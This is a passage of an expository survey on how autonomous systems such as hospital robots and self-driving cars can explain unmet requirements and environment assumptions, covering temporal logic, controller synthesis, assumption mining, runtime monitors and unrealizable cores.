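# Explaining unmet requirements and environment assumptions of autonomous systems to human operators

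## What are requirements and environment assumptions, and why explain them?

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, that chooses its actions from what it senses. Its environment is everything outside it that affects the outcome, including rooms and doors, weather, other vehicles, and people. The system gets information about the environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators such as motors and brakes. To guarantee how the system will behave, engineers have to write down both its requirements and its environment assumptions. A requirement (or guarantee) is a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid. An environment assumption is a condition on the environment under which the system will meet its requirements. Few guarantees hold without assumptions. For example, a car can keep its distance from other vehicles only if none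 of them swerves into its path faster than it can brake.

When a system fails to meet a requirement, or a design tool finds in advance that no system could meet it, a person has to decide what to do next. That person may be an engineer, who builds the system, or an operator, who directs or supervises it in use. Both need to know why the requirement was not or cannot be met, but the explanation is usually first produced as a logical formula that most people cannot read.

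### Follow me, but avoid the kitchen

*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos et al., 2013) describes a system that lets people without technical training command a robot in ordinary English. Suppose a user in a hospital gives a robot assistant two orders, "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen". Each order is sensible, and the robot can obey both as long as the user stays in the wards and corridors. Once the user walks into the kitchen, the robot must either follow and break the second order or wait outside and break the first.

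For a computer to find this out, the orders need an exact meaning. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what is always, next or eventually true. It starts from propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false at each step in time. Two will do here: $p_K$, "the person is in the kitchen", and $r_K$, "the robot is in the kitchen". The environment settles the first, and the robot learns of it through its sensors; the robot settles the second by moving. Three operators then look along the sequence of steps, with the meanings that Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, give them:

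- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ is true at every step.
- $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ is true at the next step.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ is true at some step.

"Avoid the kitchen" becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg r_K$, which means that the robot is not in the kitchen at any step. "Next" can describe how the robot is able to move. Suppose a house has a porch that opens onto the living room and the kitchen. A robot on the porch must be in one of those three places at the next step, which is written $\mathbf{G}\,(r_{porch} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,(r_{porch} \lor r_{living} \lor r_K))$.

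"Follow me" takes more thought. Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, read it as an order that the robot should always eventually be in any room the person visits, and the software turns this into a separate goal for each room. For the kitchen, the goal can take the form

$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,(p_K \rightarrow r_K).$$

"Always eventually" means infinitely often. However long one waits, there will be another moment when the person is out of the kitchen or the robot is in there too. The person defeats this goal by walking in and staying. A stricter version, $\mathbf{G}\,(p_K \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,r_K)$, would count even a brief visit as a failure unless the robot came to the kitchen later. The phrase alone does not show which version the user meant, so formalizing it requires interpretation before any analysis begins.

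### Assumptions imply requirements

A specification joins the assumptions and the requirements in one formula: if the assumptions hold, the requirements will be met. Suppose the user is willing to assume that the person never enters the kitchen. The specification is then

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg p_K \;\rightarrow\; \big(\mathbf{G}\,\neg r_K \,\land\, \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,(p_K \rightarrow r_K) \,\land\, \dots\big),$$

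where the dots stand for the goals for the other rooms and the rules of movement. In logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A robot whose user strolls into the kitchen has therefore kept to its specification, whatever it does afterwards. The user, meanwhile, sees a robot that has stopped following.

The same feature can cause problems for the person who writes the specification. If the assumptions contradict one another, they can never all hold, so any behaviour satisfies the specification. Raman and Kress-Gazit warn in *Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* that software may then produce a controller that does nothing, and they treat this as a fault that needs explaining as much as an outright failure does.

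Much of the work on robots uses GR(1), a restricted form of LTL specification. Each side of the implication may contain only starting conditions, rules that apply at every step, and "always eventually" goals. This restriction allows efficient algorithms for building the robot's controller from the specification.

### Synthesis as a game

A controller is the rule the system uses to choose its actions based on what it has sensed. In controller synthesis, a computer constructs that rule from the specification, instead of a programmer writing and testing it. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes a synthesis method for robots that takes a model of the robot, a task and a class of admissible environments, and generates a controller that achieves the task in every environment of that class.

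The algorithm treats the problem as a two-player game between the environment and the robot. At each step, the environment determines what the sensors will report, and the robot responds by moving or by switching something on or off. The game never ends, and the robot wins if the whole infinite sequence of steps satisfies the specification. A controller is a winning strategy for the robot, which gives a response to anything the environment may do. The algorithm models the environment as an opponent because a guarantee has to cover the worst case that the assumptions allow, even though the user of a hospital robot, for example, isn't trying to make it fail.

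This all-or-nothing character makes explanation possible. *Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018) describes synthesis as ending either in a correct controller or in a proof that the task cannot be done, and such a proof contains the reasons why it cannot.

A specification that no controller can meet is unachievable, and it is either unsatisfiable or unrealizable. It is unsatisfiable if the requirements are impossible to meet whatever the environment does. Examples are "Don't go to the kitchen" together with "Visit the kitchen", and an order to patrol a building whose two halves are not connected. A specification is unrealizable if the robot could succeed in some circumstances but an environment that respects the assumptions can prevent it. The patrol order is unrealizable if the halves are connected by a door that somebody may close. "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen"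 are also unrealizable together if the specification assumes nothing about the person, because the robot can obey both orders if the person stays out of the kitchen but not if the person goes in.

Unrealizable specifications can look harmless. One of Raman and Kress-Gazit's examples is a single rule requiring a robot playing hide-and-seek to be on the porch one step after it hears the whistle. If the robot hears the whistle in the bedroom, it has no legal move, because the porch is more than one step away. Someone reading the rule without the map would not notice this problem.

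When the environment can win, the algorithm can also produce a counterstrategy, which is a plan by which the environment forces the system to fail while staying within the assumptions. For the hospital robot, the plan is short, since the person only has to go into the kitchen and stay there. In general, a counterstrategy is a table of states, each with the sensor readings that come next. This table can be large, so the software that Lignos and colleagues describe presents it as an interactive game in which the user plays the robot. The computer puts the person in the kitchen, the user tries to follow, and the screen shows that the move conflicts with "Avoid the kitchen".

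A counterstrategy consists of sensor readings, not the events that cause them. In another example from *Unsynthesizable Cores*, a robot must travel the length of a building but may not pass through one region while it senses a person. The environment wins by keeping the "person" sensor on. The robot can move among the first few rooms forever without breaking a rule, but it never reaches its goal. A person staying in the corridor would have this effect, and so would a sensor stuck on.

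### Three failures that look the same

Suppose an operator finds the hospital robot motionless in a corridor while the person it should be following is in another room. The message "I cannot follow" would be true but nearly useless, because at least three different things may have gone wrong.

The requirements may conflict. The user gave both orders with no assumption about the kitchen, and the robot is now in the situation the counterstrategy leads to. Analysis could have revealed this before the robot moved. The remedy is to change what the robot has to do. Lignos and colleagues name the two obvious ways: dropping the ban on the kitchen, or adding the assumption that the person will never go in.

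In another case, the specification already contains that assumption and the synthesized controller is correct, but the person has gone into the kitchen anyway. Because the assumption has failed, redesigning the controller to the same specification would not help. Someone can instead ask the person to come out, or take over the robot by hand. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) states that a system does not have to meet its specification once an assumption fails, but he still wants it to detect the failure and fall back on actions that preserve a core of safety.

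The remaining possibility is that the model of the world is wrong. The orders are compatible and the person is in a ward, not the kitchen, but the map shows a doorway that a bed is now blocking, or the robot has located the person in the wrong room. Users rarely see this part of the specification. LTLMoP, the open-source toolkit behind these hospital examples, adds the map to the formula automatically, so a user who typed two sentences is relying on many conditions they never wrote. A monitor, a program that checks during operation whether an assumption holds, would correctly report that the person is not in the kitchen, but this would not reveal the problem. Analyzing the specification again would not help either, because the analysis would use the same faulty map. Lignos and colleagues similarly limit their explanations to logical causes, leaving out failures caused by how the vehicle physically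 moves.

Errors of this last kind are common enough to trouble people who build real systems. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report that engineers formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris. The requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but trials on a physical testbed exposed gaps.

Whether a problem counts as a failed assumption or a wrong model depends on what the engineers wrote down. If they had stated "the ward door is passable" as an assumption, the bed in the doorway would count as a failed assumption and a monitor could catch it. But they cannot state everything. Seshia points out that in city traffic, designers may not even know which objects and agents belong in the model, let alone how these will behave.

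A failure can also come before all of these, when the robot misunderstands the request. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a dissertation on robots that carry out spoken or written requests, lists three questions about such a robot: whether it understood what the user meant, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture still matches reality. The last two concern the model. The first concerns the translation from English. If that translation is wrong, the robot may perfectly meet a requirement the user didn't intend, as could happen with the two versions of "Follow me". Analyzing the formula alone cannot detect this error, but showing the user the robot's interpretation might.

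### Where the demand for explanation comes from

Software for checking specifications traditionally reported only "success" or "failure". The hospital robot's designers improved on this for requirements by telling users which of their sentences clashed. The idea that a system should also explain its assumptions came from research on proving AI systems correct. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017, first version July 2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed that engineers identify what a system must assume about its environment to meet its requirements, and that the system be able to monitor those assumptions as it runs. They added that, if there is a human operator, one might also want the assumptions to be translatable into terms a person can understand, so that the system can explain why it may not be able to meet a requirement.

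They recognized that an assumption may have to be stronger if people are to understand it and software is to monitor it. Ideally, assumptions should be as weak as possible, so that the guarantee covers more situations. For the goal $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,(p_K \rightarrow r_K)$, for example, it is enough to assume that the person always comes out of the kitchen again, $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\neg p_K$. But no monitor could detect that this assumption had failed, because a person who has been in the kitchen for three hours may still come out. The assumption that the person never enters the kitchen is stronger, but it is easy to understand and a monitor can detect the moment it fails. However, it also fails when somebody goes in for ten seconds to fetch a cup, even though this would do no harm.

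Seshia repeated the request in 2019, saying that the explanations would help engineers debug and repair the system offline and would help with its control while it runs. An engineer can spend an afternoon working through a counterstrategy, but an operator may be a nurse with other duties. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends alerts to all staff members' phones, both for hazards such as a patient on the floor and for its own internal failures. Anyone who asks can get an explanation.

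The range of people owed an explanation has since widened. Farrell and colleagues, whose report came from a week-long workshop of 30 researchers and practitioners in June 2024, list end-users, domain experts, technicians and regulators, and in some cases lawyers or investigators. People who share a task with a machine need to coordinate with it safely. A regulator may want to know whether the engineers tested enough and whether their simplifications of the world were appropriate, which concerns the model more than any single failure. After an accident, an investigator has to trace a fault to its origin to settle who is liable. The list reflects specialists' conclusions from discussion, not a survey of nurses or lawyers, but it shows that one wording of an explanation is unlikely to suit all of these people.

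On the wording itself the early papers offer no help. When Seshia turns the 2019 proposal into a formal problem, he asks for assumptions that are cheap to monitor, that fail early enough to leave time for a response, and that are as weak as possible. Being understandable to a human is not among the criteria, and the method's output is a set of LTL formulas. In his example, car A has to keep car B in sight on a road divided into numbered squares, with a third car, C, nearby. One of the three parts of the resulting assumption is

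$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((p_A = 4 \land p_B = 6 \land p_C = 1) \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{X}\,(p_B = 8 \land p_C = 5)\big),$$

where $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the squares that the cars occupy. Word for word: whenever A is in square 4, B in square 6 and C in square 1, it will not happen that at the next step B is in square 8 and C in square 5. What the driver of car A would want to hear is that car C may be about to block the view of car B. Seshia gives no method for getting from the formula to that sentence. The hospital robot's software could at least point back to an order that the user had typed, whereas an assumption that an algorithm has worked out has no sentence behind it.

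## How can a system find out what it assumes about its environment?

An algorithm produced the formula about cars A, B and C without predicting what the other drivers will do. Seshia calls this approach introspective environment modelling. Engineers normally model the environment first and then check whether the system works in it, but they cannot model city traffic with confidence. Introspective modelling therefore starts from what they know, the system and its sensors, and works out the conditions under which the system will meet its requirement.

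Engineers may know which objects matter and how they move, and lack only some numbers, such as how hard the car in front can brake. They can often measure these. Seshia focuses on harder cases, such as city traffic, where the objects or their behaviour are unknown.

### The problem and its side conditions

A system has an internal state $x_S$, receives sensor readings $y$, and sends commands $z$ to its actuators. Its environment has a state $x_E$. The requirement people care about, $\Phi^*$, concerns $x_S$ and $x_E$, such as "never touch anything" for a car. Software cannot check this directly, because $x_E$ includes objects that no sensor has picked up. Engineers therefore substitute a requirement $\Phi$ over $x_S$, $y$ and $z$, such as "never touch anything the sensors detect".

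The substitution is safe only if the sensors are good enough. To make that precise, Seshia uses a sensor model $\Sigma$, the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment. An environment is consistent with $\Sigma$ if it produces only such sequences, and in every consistent environment a system that satisfies $\Phi$ must also satisfy $\Phi^*$. The problem is then to take the system, $\Sigma$ and $\Phi$ and find an assumption $\Psi(x_S, y, z)$ such that the system satisfies

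$$\Psi \rightarrow \Phi$$

in every environment consistent with $\Sigma$. This is the form that the hospital robot's specification had. The difference is that nobody supplies $\Psi$, and that $\Psi$ may mention only what the system can sense or do.

As it stands, the problem has a worthless solution, because a contradictory $\Psi$ makes the implication true of any system. The three conditions that Seshia adds are, in more detail:

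- A monitor must be able to check $\Psi$ cheaply. The time and memory it needs should grow more slowly than the record of readings, and ideally not grow at all.
- If $\Psi$ fails and the system then violates $\Phi$, there must be enough lead time between the two for some mitigating action.
- $\Psi$ should be the weakest assumption that meets the other conditions, "for some reasonable definition" of weakest.

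### Five cars in the slow lane

Seshia first works an example by hand. A self-driving car travels at 20 m/s (45 mph) in an empty lane. In the lane to its right is a line of five slow cars, A to E, any of which might pull out. The car carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, with a range of 300 m, and for simplicity its estimates of position and speed are perfect. The requirement is to keep a distance greater than zero from every object that the lidar detects, for the next $\tau$ seconds:

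$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,\tau]} \bigwedge_{o} \mathrm{dist}(x_{car}, x_o) > 0.$$

The subscript restricts "always" to the next $\tau$ seconds. It comes from extensions of LTL such as signal temporal logic (STL), which handles measured quantities and time limits.

What must the slow cars not do? Lanes are about 3 m wide and the vehicles at most 2 m, so two cars that each keep to the middle of their lanes have 1 m between their sides. Seshia takes a braking distance of 40 m and says that the car needs 2 seconds to stop, which gives $\tau = 2$. A neighbour that crosses the 1 m gap in 2 seconds moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, and this is the limit set for car B. Car A, the first in the line, gets a limit of 1 m/s, which would suit a car only one second away. Cars C, D and E are beyond the braking distance and may do as they like. The assumption is

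$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,\Delta]}\,(v_A < 1 \,\land\, v_B < 0.5),$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the sideways speeds and $\Delta$ is the few milliseconds between two sensor readings. The monitor has to work out the condition afresh at each reading, since the gaps and distances will have changed.

The 2-second stopping time is wrong. A car covers 40 m in 2 seconds at a constant 20 m/s, but a car braking evenly from 20 m/s to a stop averages 10 m/s, so it takes 4 seconds. With 4 seconds to cross the 1 m gap, car B becomes dangerous at 0.25 m/s, half the published limit. A monitor built to the published numbers would not raise an alarm if car B drifted over at 0.4 m/s. Car B would close the gap in 2.5 seconds, and the self-driving car would still be moving at 7.5 m/s even if it had braked from the start.

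The correction changes the numbers but not the method. The result is unusually easy to state in words: no car close ahead in the slow lane is drifting towards us faster than a certain speed. But Seshia calls the manual reasoning tedious, even for a scene this small with a perfect sensor, and wants an algorithm to do it.

### Mining an assumption from a counterstrategy

The algorithm he uses dates from 2014, when Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, needed to know when a self-driving car should hand control to its driver. It begins by trying to synthesize a controller from the requirements and whatever assumptions the engineers have already written. If that succeeds, no further assumption is necessary. If the specification is unrealizable, the synthesis software produces a counterstrategy, and the algorithm looks for a small set of environment moves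 whose removal would make that counterstrategy fail. It goes through these steps:

1. **Fix the form of the answer.** The assumption must be a conjunction of clauses $\mathbf{G}(a_i \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{X}\,b_i)$, where $a_i$ describes the current sensor readings and outputs, and $b_i$ the next sensor readings. Each clause means "in situation $a_i$, the environment does not do $b_i$ next". To check it, a monitor has to remember only the previous step.
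2. **Draw the counterstrategy as a graph.** Each node is a situation in the game, and each edge is a move that the counterstrategy makes together with a legal reply by the system.
3. **Mark the error nodes.** At some nodes the environment's next move leaves the system without any legal reply, so the system will break a rule. Other nodes lie on cycles in which the environment can hold the system forever, so that it never reaches a goal. The algorithm shrinks each group of nodes connected by cycles to a single error node, which leaves a graph without cycles.
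4. **Give each edge a weight.** An edge that leads straight to an error node has weight 1. Any other edge out of node $q$ has weight $\mathrm{pen}(q)\cdot \mathrm{len}(q)/c(q)$. Here $c(q)$ is the number of moves open to the environment at $q$, $\mathrm{len}(q)$ is the number of steps to the nearest error node, and $\mathrm{pen}(q)$ is a penalty that the designers choose so that the weight stays below 1.
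5. **Find the cheapest cut.** A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from a starting node to an error node. The algorithm considers only edges that begin at least $T$ steps before any error node, and standard methods then find the cut with the smallest total weight.
6. **Read off the assumption.** Each edge in the cut becomes one clause.

The weights account for two drawbacks of an early warning. A warning far from any error node is likely to be unnecessary, because the environment would have to make several bad moves in a row to reach one, and Li and colleagues assume for simplicity that it moves at random. It also leaves the person in charge for longer. The number $T$ is the minimum number of steps between the environment breaking a clause and the failure.

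A small example by Li and colleagues, with one input $x$ and one output $y$, shows that a mined assumption can conflict with an existing one. We can read $x$ as "the door is open" and $y$ as "the robot goes through". The engineers assume that the door will be closed again and again, $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\neg x$. The robot must go through again and again, but never when the door is closed. The counterstrategy is to keep the door shut for good. The algorithm cuts three edges, and the three resulting clauses together require that the door is never closed at the next step as long as the robot obeys its own rule. The engineers' own assumption rules this out, so the mined one is certain to fail, and the specification is achievable only on paper. The sensible assumption would be that the door keeps opening, $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,x$, but the template cannot express it because it allows only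 statements about two consecutive steps.

### Car A loses sight of car B

In the car-following example, the numbered squares form two lanes, with the odd numbers up to 9 in one and the even numbers up to 10 in the other. Car A has to keep car B in view and can see two squares ahead unless something is in the way. At each step, cars A and C can move forward up to two squares, but car B can move only one, because a faster car B could drive away. Other rules forbid collisions and stop side-by-side cars from swapping lanes.

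No controller can guarantee this. If car B is in square 8, car C in square 5 and car A in square 4 or 6, car C can make car A lose sight of car B in one more step. With $T = 1$, the algorithm returns three clauses, the first of which appeared at the end of the previous section. All three have the same "if" part, so one formula can hold them:

$$\mathbf{G}\Big((p_A{=}4 \land p_B{=}6 \land p_C{=}1) \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{X}\big((p_B{=}8 \land p_C{=}5) \lor (p_B{=}6 \land p_C{=}3) \lor (p_B{=}6 \land p_C{=}5)\big)\Big).$$

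From this starting position, car C must not move up two squares, whether or not car B advances, and it must not move up one square if car B stays where it is. The formula allows car C to take square 3 when car B advances to square 8, presumably because car A can then move up behind car B.

The assumption concerns only the initial arrangement of the three cars. A drive that begins elsewhere on the grid would need different clauses.

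### What makes an assumption the weakest?

In this algorithm, "weakest" means the smallest total weight. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) showed earlier, in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, why some convention like this is necessary. If one assumption counts as weaker than another only when it permits everything the other permits and more, there may be no single weakest assumption that is sufficient, meaning that it makes the specification achievable.

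Their proof uses a short formula, which can be illustrated by a robot that must meet a visitor at one of two doors and has to choose a door at the start. "The visitor comes to the front door" is a sufficient assumption, because the robot can wait there. "The visitor comes to the back door" is sufficient for the same reason. An assumption weaker than both would have to allow the visitor to come to either door, and the robot would then have to choose without knowing which one.

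Chatterjee and colleagues also give an example from their work on hardware, where a circuit must eventually grant every request but may not issue a grant in the step after a "cancel" signal or after another grant. The circuit cannot meet this requirement if the environment sends "cancel" forever. Assuming that "cancel" is never sent would rule this out, but a circuit built on that assumption could ignore the signal. It is better to assume that "cancel" is off infinitely often, though this restricts the environment even when there are no requests. Assuming only that "cancel" is off at some point from each request onwards, $\mathbf{G}(req \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg cancel)$, is too weak. If the circuit has to produce its output before it reads the input, the environment can leave "cancel" off at the moment of the request and turn it on permanently one step later. It is sufficient to assume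 that "cancel" is off at some point after the step in which the request arrives, $\mathbf{G}(req \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,\neg cancel)$, and infinitely many other sufficient assumptions lie between these last two in strength.

Being weak is not enough either. The system must not be able to make the assumption false by its own actions, since it could then excuse itself from its requirements. An assumption should also leave the system's own choices alone. To meet these criteria, Chatterjee and colleagues work on the game between system and environment and build the assumption in two parts:

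- The safety part forbids certain environment moves outright. It covers exactly those moves that lead from a position where the two players could still succeed together to one where even full cooperation would fail. There is one smallest set of such moves, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.
- The liveness part requires the environment to make certain moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances. Finding the smallest set of these is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. The paper settles for a set from which no single move can be dropped.

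The output is an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) object in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* that the automaton may have no equivalent LTL formula and can be difficult for users to understand. Like Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011), they prefer to add short formulas one at a time, each ruling out the current counterstrategy. In the 2011 method, the user writes templates with blanks, and the software tries every way of filling them in. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables.

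Alur and colleagues have the software derive the templates from the counterstrategy itself. The user only picks the variables that seem to cause the problem, and picking fewer gives simpler formulas. In a variant of the request example, the environment wins by holding both "request" and "cancel" on. The software proposes the assumption that "request" must turn off again and again. This rules out the first counterstrategy, but the environment can still win with a second one that holds only "cancel" on, so the search continues. Any answer the search returns is correct, but it may find none within the depth that the user allows.

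Later methods require less from the user and add fewer formulas. *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) computes assumptions that target the requirements causing the conflict, without asking the user to choose variables. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) look for the smallest sufficient set of added assumptions.

A different criterion appears in the work of Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*. They ask for assumptions that are sufficient, that the environment can keep whatever the system does, and that are permissive. An assumption $\Psi$ is permissive if every run that meets the requirement $\Phi$ also satisfies $\Psi$, so that it never excludes a way of succeeding. They prove that three kinds of statement are always enough to build one:

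- The environment never makes a certain move.
- The environment makes a certain move only finitely often.
- If certain positions keep recurring, the environment keeps making at least one move from a given group.

The third kind must sometimes be conditional on other positions also recurring. The algorithm avoids the NP-hard problem because it does not require the smallest assumption, and it takes time proportional to at most $n^4$ for a game with $n$ positions. On 230 benchmark games it took 65 seconds on average, and it was faster on every game than GIST, a tool based on the older approach. The team had to re-implement GIST because the original was no longer available. GIST exceeded the one-hour limit on 59 games and found no sufficient assumption on another 20.

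### A weak assumption gives a late warning

Anand and colleagues designed permissive assumptions for components whose builders work separately and need to keep every form of cooperation open. For a monitor, permissiveness is a drawback. Every successful run satisfies a permissive assumption, so a run that breaks the assumption cannot succeed. The monitor therefore never raises a false alarm, but by the time it raises an alarm, the requirement can no longer be met. The failure may still be some steps away, which would leave time to limit the damage.

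To get a warning while the requirement can still be saved, one has to accept an assumption that rules out some harmless runs. In the car-following example, car C may pull up to square 5 and then give way, so that car B stays in view, but the monitor will already have raised the alarm. Li and colleagues mention that other drivers often yield, and they use the weights in their graph to try to keep such alarms rare. A larger $T$ moves the cut further back from the failure, where a greater share of the alarms will be unnecessary. Seshia's first and third conditions also conflict. The liveness part of a weakest assumption, such as "the person always comes out of the kitchen again", can never fail within a finite time, so the mining template leaves such statements out. The door example shows the problems this can cause.

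One could instead assume that the person never stays in the kitchen for more than ten minutes, which is weaker than "never enters the kitchen" but stronger than "always comes out again". This is enough for the robot to meet its goal of always eventually being where the person is. A monitor can check it with only a timer, a nurse would understand it at once, and a trip to fetch a cup doesn't violate it. The basic mining template cannot express this assumption either. Seshia says the template can be extended from two consecutive steps to any fixed number, but at one step per second, ten minutes would take 600 steps.

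### Large worlds and coarse grids

Seshia's own list of the mining algorithm's limits starts with size. GR(1) synthesis is fast relative to the number of situations in the game, but that number multiplies with every added object. Three cars on ten squares can stand in at most 1,000 arrangements, while five cars on a hundred squares can stand in up to ten billion. Assigning the weights adds to the problem, because the software has to store the counterstrategy node by node. Li and colleagues hoped to replace this approach in future work with symbolic algorithms, which handle large sets of situations at once. The method by Anand and colleagues is symbolic, but it computes permissive assumptions and does not provide for lead time.

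The second limit is the grid. Dividing the road into squares makes sense only if the system can plan its driving in squares, and it hides movement within each square. A car that drifts sideways at 0.25 m/s, the kind of movement that matters in the lidar example, stays in its square for several seconds and then jumps to the next lane. The lidar example avoids a grid by using measured speeds, but its reasoning was done by hand. The remaining limit is the sensor model, which in the car-following example is just a rule about which squares car A can see.

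### When the sensor is a neural network

Many autonomous systems now perceive their surroundings with a neural network that interprets camera images. Nobody can list every reading such a network might produce in all lighting and weather. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating the camera and the network as part of the environment, then computing the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe.

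Their test case is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading angle. The requirements are that the aircraft stays within 8 m of the line and turns no more than 35 degrees from it. The team first confirmed that the controller is safe if the network's estimates are always correct. They then allowed for any sequence of estimates, and marked every sequence that can take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. The assumption is that the network will produce only the remaining sequences.

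In the simplest version, where the distance and the angle each have three possible ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges for the distance, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds. Across all seven versions tested, the size of the assumption grew in proportion to the number of distance ranges, which makes the assumption practical for a monitor.

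The assumption can refer to both the true position and the estimate, or to the estimate alone. The version that refers to both yields rules that engineers can read. For example, if the aircraft is really between 2.7 and 8 m to one side and turned about 12 to 35 degrees towards that side, three of the nine possible reports are acceptable. One of the three gives the wrong position, near the centre line, but the right angle. This error is harmless because all three reports lead to the same steering command. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that their industrial partner uses such rules to help decide what to require of the network.

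A monitor on the aircraft cannot use the version that depends on the true position, because the aircraft has only the network's estimate of it. The version that uses only the estimates is always at least as strict, and for some systems no such assumption exists. One exists here because the aircraft starts on the centre line and, in the model, only steering commands change its course. The monitor can therefore work out the aircraft's position from the commands, even if the network is wrong. The model leaves out crosswinds and worn tyres, which would make this calculation inaccurate.

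To see how often the monitor would intervene, the team measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used the error rates in a probabilistic model of the whole system. With the monitor in place, the model never violated either requirement. But the probability that the monitor would have stopped the aircraft rose towards 1 as the run grew longer. It rose more slowly with the more accurate of two versions of the network. Some of the errors are large. In the published code, when the aircraft is in the outer range on the left, the network classifies it as near the centre 68% of the time.

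More recent work on learned perception either relies on people to name the environment conditions or studies how to monitor such systems at all. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), an expert lists the conditions, such as bright and dark lighting, and supplies sensor data for each one. Software then builds a probabilistic model of the network's behaviour under each condition. This gives an operator conditions with familiar names, but only those the expert thought of. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses a mismatch that affects every formula in this section. Temporal logic refers to positions and speeds, but many current systems work on a network's internal representation and never compute those quantities. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with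 Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a monitor is valid only if its software correctly turns raw signals into statements such as "a person is in the kitchen".

Engineers seldom write down assumptions about perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. More than half of the labels given to these assumptions concerned the mathematical model of the system, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Such assumptions were less common than expected even where safety depended on good measurements. One exception in the collection is a safety guarantee that holds only if at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements are missing, which a monitor can check with a counter.

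## Which requirements are in conflict?

A person can make an unachievable specification achievable by adding an assumption, or by dropping or relaxing a requirement. To choose which requirement to change, they have to know which ones conflict. A specification can contain dozens of requirements, but often only a handful are involved in the conflict. Cimatti, Roveri and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic Information for Realizability*, proposed finding these by looking for a smaller specification that is still unachievable.

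When nothing more can go, what remains is a core. With $\Psi$ for the assumptions and $G$ for the set of requirements, a core is a set $C \subseteq G$ for which

$$\Psi \rightarrow \bigwedge C$$

is unachievable, although it becomes achievable for every smaller set $C' \subset C$. Adding a requirement only restricts the system further, so it never turns an unachievable specification into an achievable one. To confirm that an unachievable set is a core, it is therefore enough to take out each member in turn and check that the rest is achievable.

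Such a core is minimal, which does not mean that it is the smallest one in the specification. Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, illustrate this with a lift that serves three floors. A call button stays lit until the lift arrives, then goes out. The requirements are:

- **Start:** the lift begins on floor 1.
- **Step:** it moves at most one floor at a time.
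- **Wait:** it does not go up when no button is lit.
- **Call 1, Call 2, Call 3:** it eventually answers a call from each floor.
- **Visit 1, Visit 2, Visit 3:** it visits each floor infinitely often.

If nobody ever presses a button, a lift that starts on floor 1 has to stay there, so Start, Wait and Visit 2 form a core. The specification has six cores. Five contain three requirements each, and the sixth contains four (Step, Wait, Call 1 and Visit 3). The sixth is also minimal, because removing any one of its requirements leaves three that are achievable together.

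Finding a smallest core is harder than finding a minimal one, and Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no practical algorithm for it. But the difference between a smallest core and a minimal one may matter little. Maoz and Shalom tested their software on two collections of unrealizable specifications, 40 in total, that students had written for Lego robots. The first core the software found had an average of 5.14 requirements in one collection and 4.5 in the other. The smallest cores they could find averaged 5.07 and 3.92.

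### Deadlock and livelock

A robot can fail in two ways. In deadlock, it reaches a state from which its rules permit no next move, as the hide-and-seek robot does when it hears the whistle in the bedroom. In livelock, it can keep moving forever but can never reach one of its goals without breaking a rule. The lift is in livelock if nobody presses a button. It can wait on floor 1 indefinitely without failing at any particular moment.

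Deadlock and livelock can each occur in unsatisfiable and in unrealizable specifications. They need different analyses because a deadlock occurs after a definite number of steps, so a formula about those steps can capture it, while a livelock never reaches such an end point.

### Unrolling the rules over time

Raman and Kress-Gazit's method removes time from the problem so that a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver can handle it. A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. If none exist, many solvers also return a minimal set of clauses that cannot all be true.

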